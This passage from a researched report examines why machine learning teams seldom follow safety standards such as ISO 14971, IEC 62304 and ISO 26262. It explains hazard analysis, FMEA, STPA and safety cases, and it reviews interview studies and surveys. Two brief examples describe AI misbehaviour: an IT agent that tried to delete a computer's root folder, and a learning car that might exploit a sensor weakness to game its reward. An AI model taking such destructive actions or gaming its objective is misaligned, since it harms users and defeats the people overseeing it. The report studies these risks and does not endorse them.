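# Why machine learning teams rarely adopt established safety engineering standards

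## What do safety engineering standards require a team to do?

Safety engineering involves working out how a system could hurt people before it goes into use, and designing it so that it does not. Manufacturers of medical devices, cars and aircraft follow written standards that specify the analyses a team must carry out, the records it must keep and the tests it must run. Three of these standards cover much of the software that lives depend on: ISO 14971, on managing the risks of medical devices; IEC 62304, on the software in those devices; and ISO 26262, on the electronics and software in cars. Most teams that build machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer, use none of them. The reasons may include a mismatch between the standards and the technology, as well as developers' training, their incentives and the way companies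 divide responsibility.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) dates safety engineering to the years around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many losses and accidents came from avoidable design flaws and from human factors. The usual software example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. If an operator typed in the treatment details quickly and treatment followed at once, the software could release a strong beam without the correct target in place, even if no part was worn or broken. Patients suffered severe and sometimes fatal radiation injuries, according to *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*, by the training firm Medical Device HQ. IEC 62304 appeared only in 2006, some two decades later, and the guide describes it as uncertain whether the standard would have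 prevented all of the machine's problems. The accidents therefore illustrate the kind of failure such standards are meant to prevent, without showing that the standards succeed.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety standards distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, words that everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. The current edition of ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The beam of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine was a hazard even when everything worked. A patient under the strong beam with no target in place was in what the standard calls a hazardous situation, and the resulting burn was the harm.

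The car industry defines harm more narrowly. Under ISO 26262, harm means only physical injury or damage to health, so a wrecked car with nobody hurt does not count (Schildbach, 2018, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*). Neither standard aims at zero risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which compares definitions across industries, gives the medical definition of safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". ISO 26262 uses the term "unreasonable" risk, and what is unreasonable in a given context depends on society's moral views.

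A medical manufacturer makes these judgements for an intended use, which is its own statement of what the product is for, who uses it and where. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses it did not intend but could readily predict from how people behave.

### Voluntary standards and the laws behind them

A consensus standard is a set of requirements that an industry committee has agreed on. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the best-known ones, and national bodies vote on them. All 30 ISO members that voted on the 2015 amendment to IEC 62304 approved it, according to the European edition, CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015). In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company conforms by meeting the requirements, and it can declare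 its own conformance or have an outside body certify it. The IEC does not certify conformance itself.

A safety standard binds no one until a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may go on sale. Its guidance for manufacturers, *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), states that using a standard is optional unless a regulation incorporates it. A manufacturer may address the same safety question another way. But if the FDA has formally recognised a standard, the manufacturer can file a declaration of conformity to it, which typically reduces paperwork and may shorten the review. A false declaration is a prohibited act. Conformity generally satisfies only part of what the FDA needs, because a device may raise questions that no recognised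 standard covers.

The law requires evidence that the device is safe, and following the standard is a familiar way to produce it. A firm may legally ignore the standard, but it must then persuade the regulator with its own arguments. Europe works similarly. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee, says that European Union law sets "essential requirements" for each sector and harmonised standards supply the detail. It adds that ISO 26262, ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 often form the basis of national rules around the world. The American aviation authority generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the road safety authority more often gets involved near the end.

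The pressure on carmakers to follow ISO 26262 comes largely from the risk of lawsuits. The standard is not itself law in the United States or the European Union, Schildbach writes, but a European manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even without fault. Some countries, including Germany, excuse a manufacturer that could not have avoided or noticed the defect given the state of technology at the time, and lawyers take ISO 26262 to be a more or less complete record of that state. An American manufacturer likewise strengthens its case by showing that it matched or surpassed the industry's best practice. Schildbach knew of little or no case law that tested any of this, and experts disputed the exact legal effect.

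### ISO 14971: managing the risks of a medical device

Risk management starts with a plan and continues for as long as any device is in use. For example, a manufacturer of infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient at a set rate, first writes a risk management plan, assigns competent people and opens a file for the records.

The team starts with risk analysis, in which it writes down the intended use and the foreseeable misuse (a tired nurse enters 50 instead of 5.0), identifies the hazards and the situations in which they could reach a patient, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The team then moves to risk evaluation, comparing each estimate with the criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk is too high, the team chooses and implements a control, such as a limit on the dose that the pump will accept. It then judges the remaining risk, weighs it against the medical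 benefit where necessary, and checks whether the control has created a new risk. For instance, a dose limit could block a large dose that a doctor intends to give in an emergency.

After judging the individual risks, the team judges the overall residual risk, which is the risk left once all the controls are in place. Before sale, it checks whether it has carried out its plan. The manufacturer must then collect information from production and use, review it for anything relevant to safety, and act on what it finds.

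The standard requires the manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, so two companies with quite different thresholds can both conform. Conformance is good evidence that a team followed a disciplined process, but weaker evidence of how safe the result is. In March 2025, ISO confirmed the 2019 edition instead of issuing a new one.

### IEC 62304: the life cycle of medical software

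Hardware fails at random, at rates engineers can estimate, but software errors are systematic. They come from mistaken requirements or coding bugs and are present in every copy of the program. Engineers also can't test software exhaustively. For these reasons, Schildbach reports, engineers widely agree that the development process matters more to software quality than any amount of testing at the end, so software safety standards mostly specify how a team should work.

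The current edition of IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2015), combines the 2006 original with its amendment. The team must plan development, analyze requirements, design the architecture and the details, write and verify the individual units, integrate them, test the whole system and release it. The standard treats maintenance as equally important because many incidents in the field trace back to servicing or inappropriate updates. Throughout development and maintenance, the team must also manage the software's risks, control versions and changes, and resolve problems that users or testers report. IEC 62304 builds directly on ISO 14971, so a team cannot properly follow it without a risk management process for the whole device.

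How much of this a team must do depends on the software's safety class. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, gives the simple version:

- Class A: no injury is possible.
- Class B: injury is possible, but not serious injury.
- Class C: death or serious injury is possible, as with software that controls a ventilator.

If the manufacturer assigns no class, the software counts as class C. Since 2015, class A has also included software that could contribute to a hazardous situation, if controls reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Hardware or another mechanism that reduces the risk of injury can lower the class, as *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* explains. That gives teams a strong reason to put a simple mechanical or electronic safeguard around complicated code. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, which describes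 applying the European version to a radiotherapy unit, reports that class B takes much more time and money than class A.

An assessor checks conformance to IEC 62304 by inspecting the required documents and the team's processes. The standard does not prescribe an organisation chart, document format or life cycle model, so a team may work in short iterations if it maps the required activities onto them. *Medical device software*, from the British standards body BSI, describes a draft second edition that explicitly covers health software with machine learning and uses the term "process rigour level" where the current edition uses "class".

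### ISO 26262: grading the hazards of a car

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, adapts a more general standard, IEC 61508, for the car industry. It covers functional safety, meaning protection against harm from malfunctioning electrical, electronic or software systems. It does not cover systems that work as their designers intended but are dangerous because the designers intended the wrong thing. Other documents address this gap, including ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended function and ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

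The team first defines the function it is building, then carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. One common way to find hazards is to apply a fixed set of guide words to every function. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), a study of automated vehicles in a depot, the engineers used four guide words and identified eight hazards. The guide words were loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. Because the same fault can be trivial in one setting and deadly in another, the engineers considered the hazards at speeds below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, with and without restrictions on where people could walk.

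The team gives each hazardous event three scores. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the fault occurs. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well an average, fit driver could avoid the harm. The three scores determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how much rigour the function needs.

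Suppose a car's automatic braking fails to respond to a pedestrian. A simple heuristic in an appendix to *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates severity S3 where pedestrians are at risk and exposure E4 on urban roads. If the driver has little chance of stepping in, controllability is C3. Schildbach's shortcut for looking up the grade is to add the three numbers. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means ASIL C, 8 means ASIL B and 7 means ASIL A. A lower sum, or a zero for any of the three ratings, means ordinary quality management with no special safety measures. Here 3 + 4 + 3 makes 10, so the function is ASIL D. If the team can justify C2, perhaps because an attentive driver has time to brake, the sum drops to 9 and the grade to ASIL C.

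The difference of one point changes the work:

| | Controllability C2 | Controllability C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 |
| Grade | ASIL C | ASIL D |
| Target for random hardware failures | 100 per billion hours | 10 per billion hours |
| Graceful degradation (the software keeps running with reduced functions after a fault) | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
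| Independent parallel redundancy (a separate channel does the same job) | Recommended | Highly recommended |

The hardware targets come from Schildbach, and the software rows come from *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017). Both describe the 2011 edition. Salay and colleagues count 75 software techniques in the standard, each with a degree of recommendation for every grade. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that fires without cause as ASIL D, a brake light outage as B and the failure of both rear lights as A. Schildbach expects automation to raise grades, because a vehicle with no capable driver generally scores C3.

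The lookup is mechanical, but assigning the scores takes judgment. Wu and colleagues gathered 3,000 analyses from industrial projects and had two functional safety engineers review each one independently. The two agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. That is decent agreement, but the reviewers were checking existing expert analyses. Engineers who score a new system from scratch may well differ more.

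The rest of the process follows the V-model, a development sequence that pairs each level of requirements with a level of testing. The team works down the left side of the V, turning each hazard into a safety goal ("the car brakes for a pedestrian in its path"), the goal into safety requirements, and the requirements into a hardware and software design. It builds the code and circuits at the bottom. It then works up the right side, testing the units, the integrated parts, and finally the vehicle, each against the requirements at the same level on the left. A requirement takes on the highest ASIL of the goals it serves, so a goal's D grade also applies to the particular pieces of software that implement it, unless sufficiently independent redundant parts allow the team to lower the grade.

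The standards require traceability, which means that the team documents the links between hazards, requirements, design and tests. An assessor can start from the pedestrian hazard and follow these links to a requirement, to the part of the design that meets it, and to the test that checks it, or trace a line of code back to the hazard. Salay and colleagues note that this assumes someone has specified each component's behaviour fully enough to check it.

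### Two ways of looking for trouble: FMEA and STPA

The standards say that a team must find its hazards, and leave it some choice of method. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA, works through a system part by part. NASA's space shuttle and American nuclear power plants are among its past uses, Rismani and colleagues report. The team lists what each part has to do, how it could fail to do it, what the effect would be, what would cause the failure and what might reveal it. It then gives three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, for likelihood of occurrence and for difficulty of detection, and multiplies them into a risk priority number. (Rismani and colleagues word the detection scale the other way round, but the product makes sense as a measure of risk only if failures that are hard to detect score high.)

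For the braking system, one row of the table might cover a fogged camera lens. A team could score the effect 10 for severity, the cause 3 for occurrence and the failure 6 for detection, for a product of 180. Adding a sensor that detects the fog might cut the detection score to 2 and the product to 60. A team should use these products only to rank the work, because a minor fault with scores of 3, 4 and 5 also comes to 60. Device makers commonly use FMEA, but it does not alone meet all the requirements of medical risk management, according to *Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices*.

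System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is newer and starts from the whole system, people included. It assigns no probabilities, and it can uncover accidents in which every part works. It has four steps, given here with the same brakes as the example:

1. Define the purpose. The team names the stakeholders, the losses they want to avoid (a pedestrian's death) and the hazards that lead to them.
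2. Model the control structure. The team draws who or what controls what, and which feedback comes back. The software commands the brakes, the driver can override the software, and both receive information about the road.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command the team considers what happens if it never comes, if it is the wrong command, or if it comes at the wrong time.
4. Identify loss scenarios. The team works out how each unsafe action could come about. The driver may, for instance, see the pedestrian and hold back in the belief that the car is about to brake.

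An FMEA of the camera, the computer and the brake pads could easily miss that last scenario, since none of them has failed.

### The safety case

A safety case ties together the many documents this work produces. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The main claim might be that a driverless shuttle is acceptably safe in a fenced depot at under 10 mph. Narrower claims, one for each hazard, support the main claim, and they are backed by analyses, test results and records from use. A reviewer can challenge any step in the argument. Because the setting is part of the claim, the team has to make the argument again if the operator takes down the fence or raises the speed limit.

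## How do we know that machine learning teams rarely use them?

Nobody appears to have counted how many machine learning teams analyse hazards, write safety cases or conform to ISO 14971, IEC 62304 or ISO 26262. The belief that few do comes from a handful of interview studies, the largest with 35 interviewees, and from bigger surveys that asked about something else. Writers on the subject tend to assume it. For example, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025), a position paper arguing for more hazard analysis, describes FMEA and STPA as "rarely adopted" as a premise rather than a finding.

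The belief is probably correct for much of the industry. How correct depends a good deal on what counts as using a standard.

### Four ways of not using a standard

Suppose a company trains the software for a small delivery robot that drives on pavements. The relevant standard might be IEC 61508, the parent of ISO 26262. If someone reports that the company "doesn't really use" it, any of these could be true:

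- The engineers have never heard of the standard.
- They know it and ignore it, perhaps because it would take too long or because they think it does not suit software that learns.
- They use its methods without claiming conformance. They have listed the ways the robot could hurt someone, capped its speed near pedestrians and tested the cap, but nobody has compared this work with the standard's requirements.
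- They claim conformance without having done the work. A consultant has filled in the documents, and the robot is the same as before. This is paper compliance.

If a survey asked companies whether they conform to IEC 61508, only the company with the empty paperwork would say yes. The company that capped the robot's speed would say no, although its robot is probably safer. A count of conforming companies can therefore overstate or understate how many do the safety work. The remedy also depends on why a company doesn't use the standard. A training course may help engineers who have never heard of it, but it will do little for a company whose managers have read it and decided not to use it.

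None of the interview studies sorts teams in this way, though their details often show which situation an interviewee was describing.

### The interviews of 2022

In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) asked practitioners how they analysed hazards. They approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals, and eight agreed to a half-hour interview. Four of the eight worked in industry, including the safety lead at a large autonomous vehicle company and the co-founder of a startup. Three were consultants and one taught software engineering for AI at a university.

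According to these interviewees, teams used formal hazard analysis mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, where they had to comply with formal standards. Teams elsewhere often skipped it because they had little incentive to do it, especially if their product was not obviously part of something physically dangerous. Only one interviewee described a formal process that the company tracked, and even that had trouble keeping up with the pace of development. Half of the interviewees were consultants or teachers with no product team of their own, so this result does not mean that one team in eight had such a process.

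In several of the accounts, people knew the methods but did not use them. The university teacher taught students fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, but saw no sign that they used it in later work. Another interviewee developed a new hazard analysis method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because they did not want to be culpable for what they found. Martelaro and colleagues do not report how many interviewees mentioned this, so it is unclear how common the motive is.

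Where safety teams existed, other engineers did not always cooperate with them. One systems engineer complained that colleagues might hold back details because they did not consider the safety side "technical enough". This is one person's account, but another interviewee described a designer whose colleagues usually left him out of hazard discussions because his job title did not include "AI". One consultant also said that some organisations carried out hazard analyses mainly to placate newer recruits, with no long-term plan to manage risk.

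The response rate was low. Martelaro and colleagues had expected more of their own contacts to agree to interviews, and they suspect that people were reluctant because talking about known risks can create legal liability. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance so that they could get approval. All eight participants thought hazard analysis was important. A sample of people who value the practice and are willing to discuss it should make it look more common than it is, yet only one described a tracked process. But eight interviews are too few to estimate a rate for the industry.

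Rismani and colleagues spoke to more people: 30 practitioners at six companies, between June and August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The interviewees specialised in the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as unfair decisions or demeaning output. Four of the six companies had formal ethics review teams or programmes. Even so, what the interviewees described looks quite different from the process in ISO 14971:

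| What ISO 14971 expects | What the interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Fixed definitions of harm, hazard and risk | Several working definitions, with none that the whole field accepts |
| A systematic search for hazards | Literature searches, brainstorming and in-house lists of questions, which varied between projects |
| Estimates of probability and severity | Deep uncertainty (one researcher could not tell whether a harm was 10% or 90% likely) |
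| Controls for every unacceptable risk | No clear guidance on which fixes were essential, so product teams' priorities and resources decided |
| Collection of safety information after release | Reliance on users, the media and outside auditors to report problems |

The comparison with ISO 14971 is a little unfair, since that standard is for medical devices with a stated use, and some of these systems had dozens of uses or none yet. But it shows the size of the gap better than any percentage now available. These companies made a real effort to find and reduce risks, but with much less of the shared vocabulary, set criteria and follow-up that a safety standard requires.

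In the second half of each interview, the researchers introduced FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and STPA, using a new surgical technique. They spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten minutes discussing it, and they alternated which method came first. The interviewees then talked through how they would apply the steps to a machine learning system they had assessed before.

The practitioners strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA offered a useful structure. One research scientist thought it would help to define failure modes and their causes explicitly, and said that machine learning had not formalised this well. Many were already somewhat familiar with processes like FMEA, and a few noticed that it resembled exercises they already did. STPA was less familiar. They liked that it starts with the people who could lose something, but they expected it to need more training and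 coordination between teams, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked before adopting it. They also questioned how either method would work for a language model or image generator that has no single defined use.

Many of the first reactions were about the companies rather than the methods. A product manager said that the two processes were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that firms would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". The manager added that companies would have to change their incentives dramatically if engineers were to assess the risks themselves. Many other interviewees also named industry culture and a lack of in-house capacity as obstacles.

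The study has limits as evidence about adoption. Of the 30 interviewees, 11 were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. None had expertise in safety engineering. The research team, several of whom worked at Google, first chose candidates whose work they knew, then asked them to suggest others. Most interviewees worked for large multinational companies and lived in North America. A company with a hardware division might well employ functional safety engineers whom this kind of recruitment would miss. The interviewees gave their first impressions of two methods after a few minutes' explanation. The interviews were not designed to establish whether anyone's company conformed to a standard.

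The interviewees' lack of safety expertise weakens their verdict on FMEA and STPA, but it also suggests that their employers weren't drawing on established safety engineering. The interviewees' job was to find the risks of machine learning at their companies, and at least some of them would probably have had a safety engineering background if their employers had been using it for that work.

### Interviews from 2025 and 2026

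The 2022 studies are old for this field and predate the spread of AI agents, which are language models that work toward a goal over many steps and use other software to act. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of such agents, all from different product teams at IBM. One developer's agent, built for IT work, had tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer.

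Much of what they heard matches the earlier interviews. Nine of the 35 said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices, so they relied on their own judgement. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that arose in other teams' components or outside what they saw as their responsibility. Eleven prioritised risks that could put the company in breach of regulations. These figures count the people who raised a theme in a fairly open conversation, rather than answers to a yes-or-no question, so the true numbers could be a good deal higher.

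The developers nevertheless did many things that a safety engineer would recognise. Seven had a person confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions. Three set time or budget limits after which the agent stopped. Some let users undo the agent's actions. One set a minimum success rate of 80%, believing that the agent did more harm than good below it. In the terms of ISO 14971, the minimum success rate is a criterion for acceptable risk and the other measures are risk controls, even if nobody at IBM described them that way. It may therefore be fairly common for teams to use some safety methods without conforming to a standard.

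Lee and colleagues also asked each developer to complete a bow-tie analysis, a diagram with a risk in the middle, its causes and the measures to prevent them on the left, and its consequences and the measures to soften them on the right. The developers used it to lay out a risk their team had already tried to reduce. This suggests that an ordinary product team can use the method, but because the researchers supplied the diagram, the exercise doesn't show that the teams used anything like it at work.

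The developers found it easier to add controls than to assess risks. Ten struggled with risk assessment because they lacked correct answers to test against or benchmarks that resembled real use. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent. Many of those controls were themselves language models, so they could fail in the same unpredictable way as the agent. To conform to a safety standard, a team would have to show that each control works, which these developers felt least equipped to do.

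These findings all come from developers who had already worked on risks, at one company with an AI ethics board and its own governance tools. Teams elsewhere may well do less. The study's questions also did not cover safety standards, so a developer who never mentioned one may not have known about it, may not have cared about it, or may have had no reason to bring it up.

In the car industry, by contrast, people do know the standards. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 about perception systems, the software that uses cameras, radar and other sensors to work out what is around a vehicle. The interviewees struggled to keep their documents up to date with the models. For example, if engineers retrain a model to predict where pedestrians will walk, not just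 detect them, but nobody updates the written requirement, the team has no agreed measure of a good prediction and no test for one. The traceability links still lead from hazard to requirement to test, but they describe an earlier version of the system.

Saeeda and Abraham call the backlog "requirements debt". The team did the original work and may fully intend to catch up, so this differs from ignoring a standard and is not quite paper compliance. But if the backlog lasts long enough, the documents an assessor reads will no longer describe the current car. The study gives no estimate of how many projects are in this state, and its interviewees came mostly from around the Swedish car industry.

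Other recent research also finds that practitioners are more aware of safety than systematic about it. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports this for people building general software on ready-made models. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a Chalmers University thesis on the newer car standard ISO/PAS 8800, reports the same pattern.

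### What the large surveys count

Most surveys with hundreds or thousands of respondents measure AI governance, which includes company policies, board oversight and who is responsible for what. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,000 organisations in 20 industries about their responsible-AI measures. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covers almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors.

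That second dataset is the nearest thing to a census. The AI Company Data Initiative found that only 13% of the companies aligned their AI strategy with a formal framework. The adoption rate for safety standards could be lower, because a company can align its strategy with a governance framework and never carry out an FMEA. It could also be higher, because the figures come from public disclosures and would miss a manufacturer that analyses hazards carefully but publishes nothing about it. And since the companies come from across the economy, many of them probably buy AI systems rather than build them.

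Surveys by certification firms are useful mainly for showing how much knowledge, claims and practice can differ. In DNV's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ViewPoint Survey*, 88% of the companies that work in IT or develop AI for others knew ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. That figure doesn't measure how many used the standard, which in any case does not replace a product safety standard like ISO 26262. Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026), a survey of 525 professionals in the United States, reports that 74% of enterprises said they were ready for an audit of their AI, but only 27% actually were. Schellman sells such audits, so it has a reason to find companies unprepared, and the exact size of the gap depends on its criteria for readiness. It is still believable that companies overstate their readiness, which suggests that a survey simply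 asking them whether they conform to a standard would overestimate conformance.

Two surveys give more direct evidence about engineering practice. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports answers collected in spring 2019, mostly about systems that act with some independence from human control. Of 41 respondents, 24% said their system had gone through certification. Of the 36 who answered a question about testing and checking, 83% had checked performance and 56% had checked safety. About a quarter of respondents followed no coding standard.

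Those figures are low for systems of this kind, but they don't prove that machine learning teams neglect safety standards. Only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, and explicit rules were about three times as common, so the low rate of certification mostly describes conventional software. If ordinary software teams also seldom certify their work, part of what looks peculiar to machine learning may be common to most software development. None of the studies compares machine learning teams with otherwise similar teams that build conventional software.

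The best evidence against a blanket "rarely" comes from the car industry. Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026), a software vendor's survey of people who develop software for vehicles, found that a majority said they still had to comply with ISO 26262. Perforce also reports that fewer respondents said so than in the previous year, and that interest in adopting ISO/PAS 8800 fell even as the use of AI rose. These changes may only reflect who happened to answer. The survey also covers car software developers in general, and having to comply with a standard does not show how well a team complies.

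### How far the evidence reaches

The claim is therefore much better supported for technology companies whose products are not subject to safety regulation than for teams that make car software. Three interview studies by different researchers, in 2022 and 2026, describe similar habits at the unregulated companies, and nothing in the larger surveys contradicts them. Car software teams know the standards and work under them, so the claim is roughly right for them only in the sense that the documents and tests for their machine learning work fall short of what the standards require. No study supports an estimate of the percentage of teams in either group that use the standards.

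The samples are probably biased in both directions. People who agree to talk about risk tend to care about it, which makes practice look better than it is. But researchers who recruit among AI ethics staff and agent developers will miss the safety engineers a company employs elsewhere, which makes practice look worse than it is. The first bias seems more important at companies that sell only software, since they may have no safety engineers. The second could be large at companies that also build vehicles or medical equipment.

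Secrecy is harder to correct for. Companies often build internal tools to evaluate their AI systems and rarely share them or let outsiders examine them, according to research reviewed in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). Some of the same research suggests that safety evaluation is often improvised, but a company that kept a rigorous hazard analysis confidential would look much the same from outside as one that had none. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) asks AI developers to describe or reference their hazard analysis method in their published safety frameworks, so that others can better judge the companies' claims about their models' risks.

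## Are the standards irrelevant to machine learning, or only thought to be?

Teams that ignore ISO 26262 or IEC 62304 can reasonably object that the rules on writing and checking code were meant for ordinary software. This objection is weak for hazard analysis, safeguards, change control and monitoring in the field, because a team can do all of these without knowing how a model works inside.

### Where a learned model does not fit

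Suppose the automatic brakes use a neural network to recognise pedestrians in camera images. The network turns each image into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training on example images, not from a programmer.

The V-model depends on a full specification of each component. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows that nobody can write one for a component that recognizes pedestrians. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but that rule misses a person in a wheelchair. It also needs definitions of a leg and an arm, which are no easier to write. An object eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects aren't pedestrians either. The training images can't replace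 a specification, because they cover a limited number of cases and often include few of the dangerous ones.

More diligence would not solve this, since engineers use machine learning here largely because they cannot write the rules. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose a check at the start of a project. If the team can fully specify a safety requirement, it should program the component without machine learning. For example, detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres needs machine learning, but to avoid a collision it may be enough to detect obstacles within 10 metres, which does not need it.

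Traceability is limited for a related reason. A team can trace the pedestrian hazard to the network and the data that trained it, but no further, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights acting together and no line of code handles wheelchairs. The team can still add a useful link by specifying what the training data must contain.

Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, means little for a neural network. ISO 26262 lists three measures of it for individual software units. The simplest counts the statements that have run, and the strictest checks that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. These help with ordinary code, where a bug may sit in a branch that no test has reached. But a typical image-recognition network does the same arithmetic on every image, so a test with a single picture of an empty road could run nearly every line.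 Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as the share of neurons that the tests activate. Salay and Czarnecki think such measures could serve the same purpose, but they offer no evidence that a high score makes a network safer.

Retraining is a problem because it can change the whole component. When a programmer fixes one function, the team can see what changed and often reuse its earlier checks on the rest. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different network even from the same data, because it can settle on any of several solutions. Two of these may behave alike but differ greatly internally, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. This objection is about how much work the standards require, though. According to the National Academies, most sector standards and regulations already require version control and fresh testing and certification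 after a change. A team that retrains its model every week can follow that rule, but it will have to retest the model each time.

The last objection is that risk management under ISO 14971 starts from the intended use, and some models have no single intended use. A general-purpose language model may draft film scripts and also answer questions about drug doses. The same kind of mistake is harmless in a script but possibly fatal in a dose, so the model's developer can't give it one severity score. The objection is much weaker for a company that builds a product on the model. A hospital tool that summarises patients' notes, for example, has an intended use even though the model inside it can do other things.

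### How much of ISO 26262 survives

In 2017, Salay and colleagues reviewed all ten parts of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 for areas where a learned component needs different treatment from ordinary software. They found five, all in the part that contains the hazard analysis and the part on software development.

The hazard analysis needs only modest changes. Machine learning brings new hazards, such as a car that learns from rewards and penalties and might exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is to other cars. The existing rules cover this hazard because its cause is a fault, a badly designed reward. They fit less well when a driver gradually loses skill because the car does most of the driving, since nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has misused anything. Salay and colleagues recommend broadening the definition of "hazard" to include such cases.

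They also conclude that failure analysis can stay as it is, because whatever goes wrong in training, the result is a wrong output for some input, which is how most software fails. That is true, but it understates the difficulty. An FMEA row that reads "misses a pedestrian" is of limited use until the team can say when this happens and how often.

The standard's software techniques apply less well to machine learning. Of the 75 techniques, 34 apply to individual units, and about 40% of those, such as the rule against using one variable name for two purposes, have no meaning for a learned component. Many of the rest work unchanged because they treat the component as a closed box, and others need some adaptation. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over are for the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

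These figures apply to designs in which ordinary code connects the learned units. In an end-to-end design, one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, so there are no separate units to assess. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard not encourage such designs.

The 2018 assessment by Salay and Czarnecki covers every requirement in Part 6, which deals with software. It first estimates how many of the recommended checking methods a team loses if it has no specification or if people cannot interpret the model. Each method counts twice if the standard highly recommends it and once if the standard recommends it. The score is the total weight of the usable methods divided by the total weight of all the methods, averaged over the four ASILs.

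| What the team lacks | Verification methods left (reviews, analysis, proof) | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | 50% | 52% |
| A model that people can interpret | 26% | 97% |

A network that recognises pedestrians usually lacks both. Salay and Czarnecki don't score that case, but its score can't be higher than the lower figure in each column. That leaves at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods.

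They then judge the requirements one at a time:

| Verdict | Requirements in Part 6 |
|---|---|
| Keep | Detecting and handling errors in the surrounding software; testing in conditions that match real use |
| Adapt | Safety requirements; unit testing; coverage measures; verification of the finished component |
| Little or no use | Coding guidelines; ten design principles, such as avoiding recursion and limiting the use of pointers |
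| Add | Twelve new requirements, on whether to use machine learning at all, the data, the choice of model, the training and the reasons for test results |

The adapted safety requirement is that the team writes the strongest partial specification it can and also specifies the data. A partial specification can be quite useful. For example, the car can reject any "pedestrian" over eight feet tall, and the team can test whether the network still recognises a person when they are moved to the other side of the image.

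ISO 26262's requirement for failed unit tests is awkward to apply to machine learning, even after adaptation. At every Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), the team must treat each failed unit test as serious and assess it carefully. The standard allows a low failure rate for hardware but not for software, and a learned component nearly always gets some of its test images wrong.

Both assessments are expert judgements by members of the same university group, and neither reports a project that tried the adapted rules. Salay and Czarnecki say that many of their proposals depend on research still in progress. It is hard to dispute that coding rules don't apply to weights, but the "adapt" verdicts are less certain because they hold only if someone can make the adaptations work.

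### What practitioners run into

Engineers who have to use the standards describe many of the same problems. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who worked on critical machine learning systems, mostly for cars and telecommunications. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model in use and reacts when something looks wrong. The paper sorts the interviewees' answers into 17 challenges in six groups, one of which is unsuitable safety standards.

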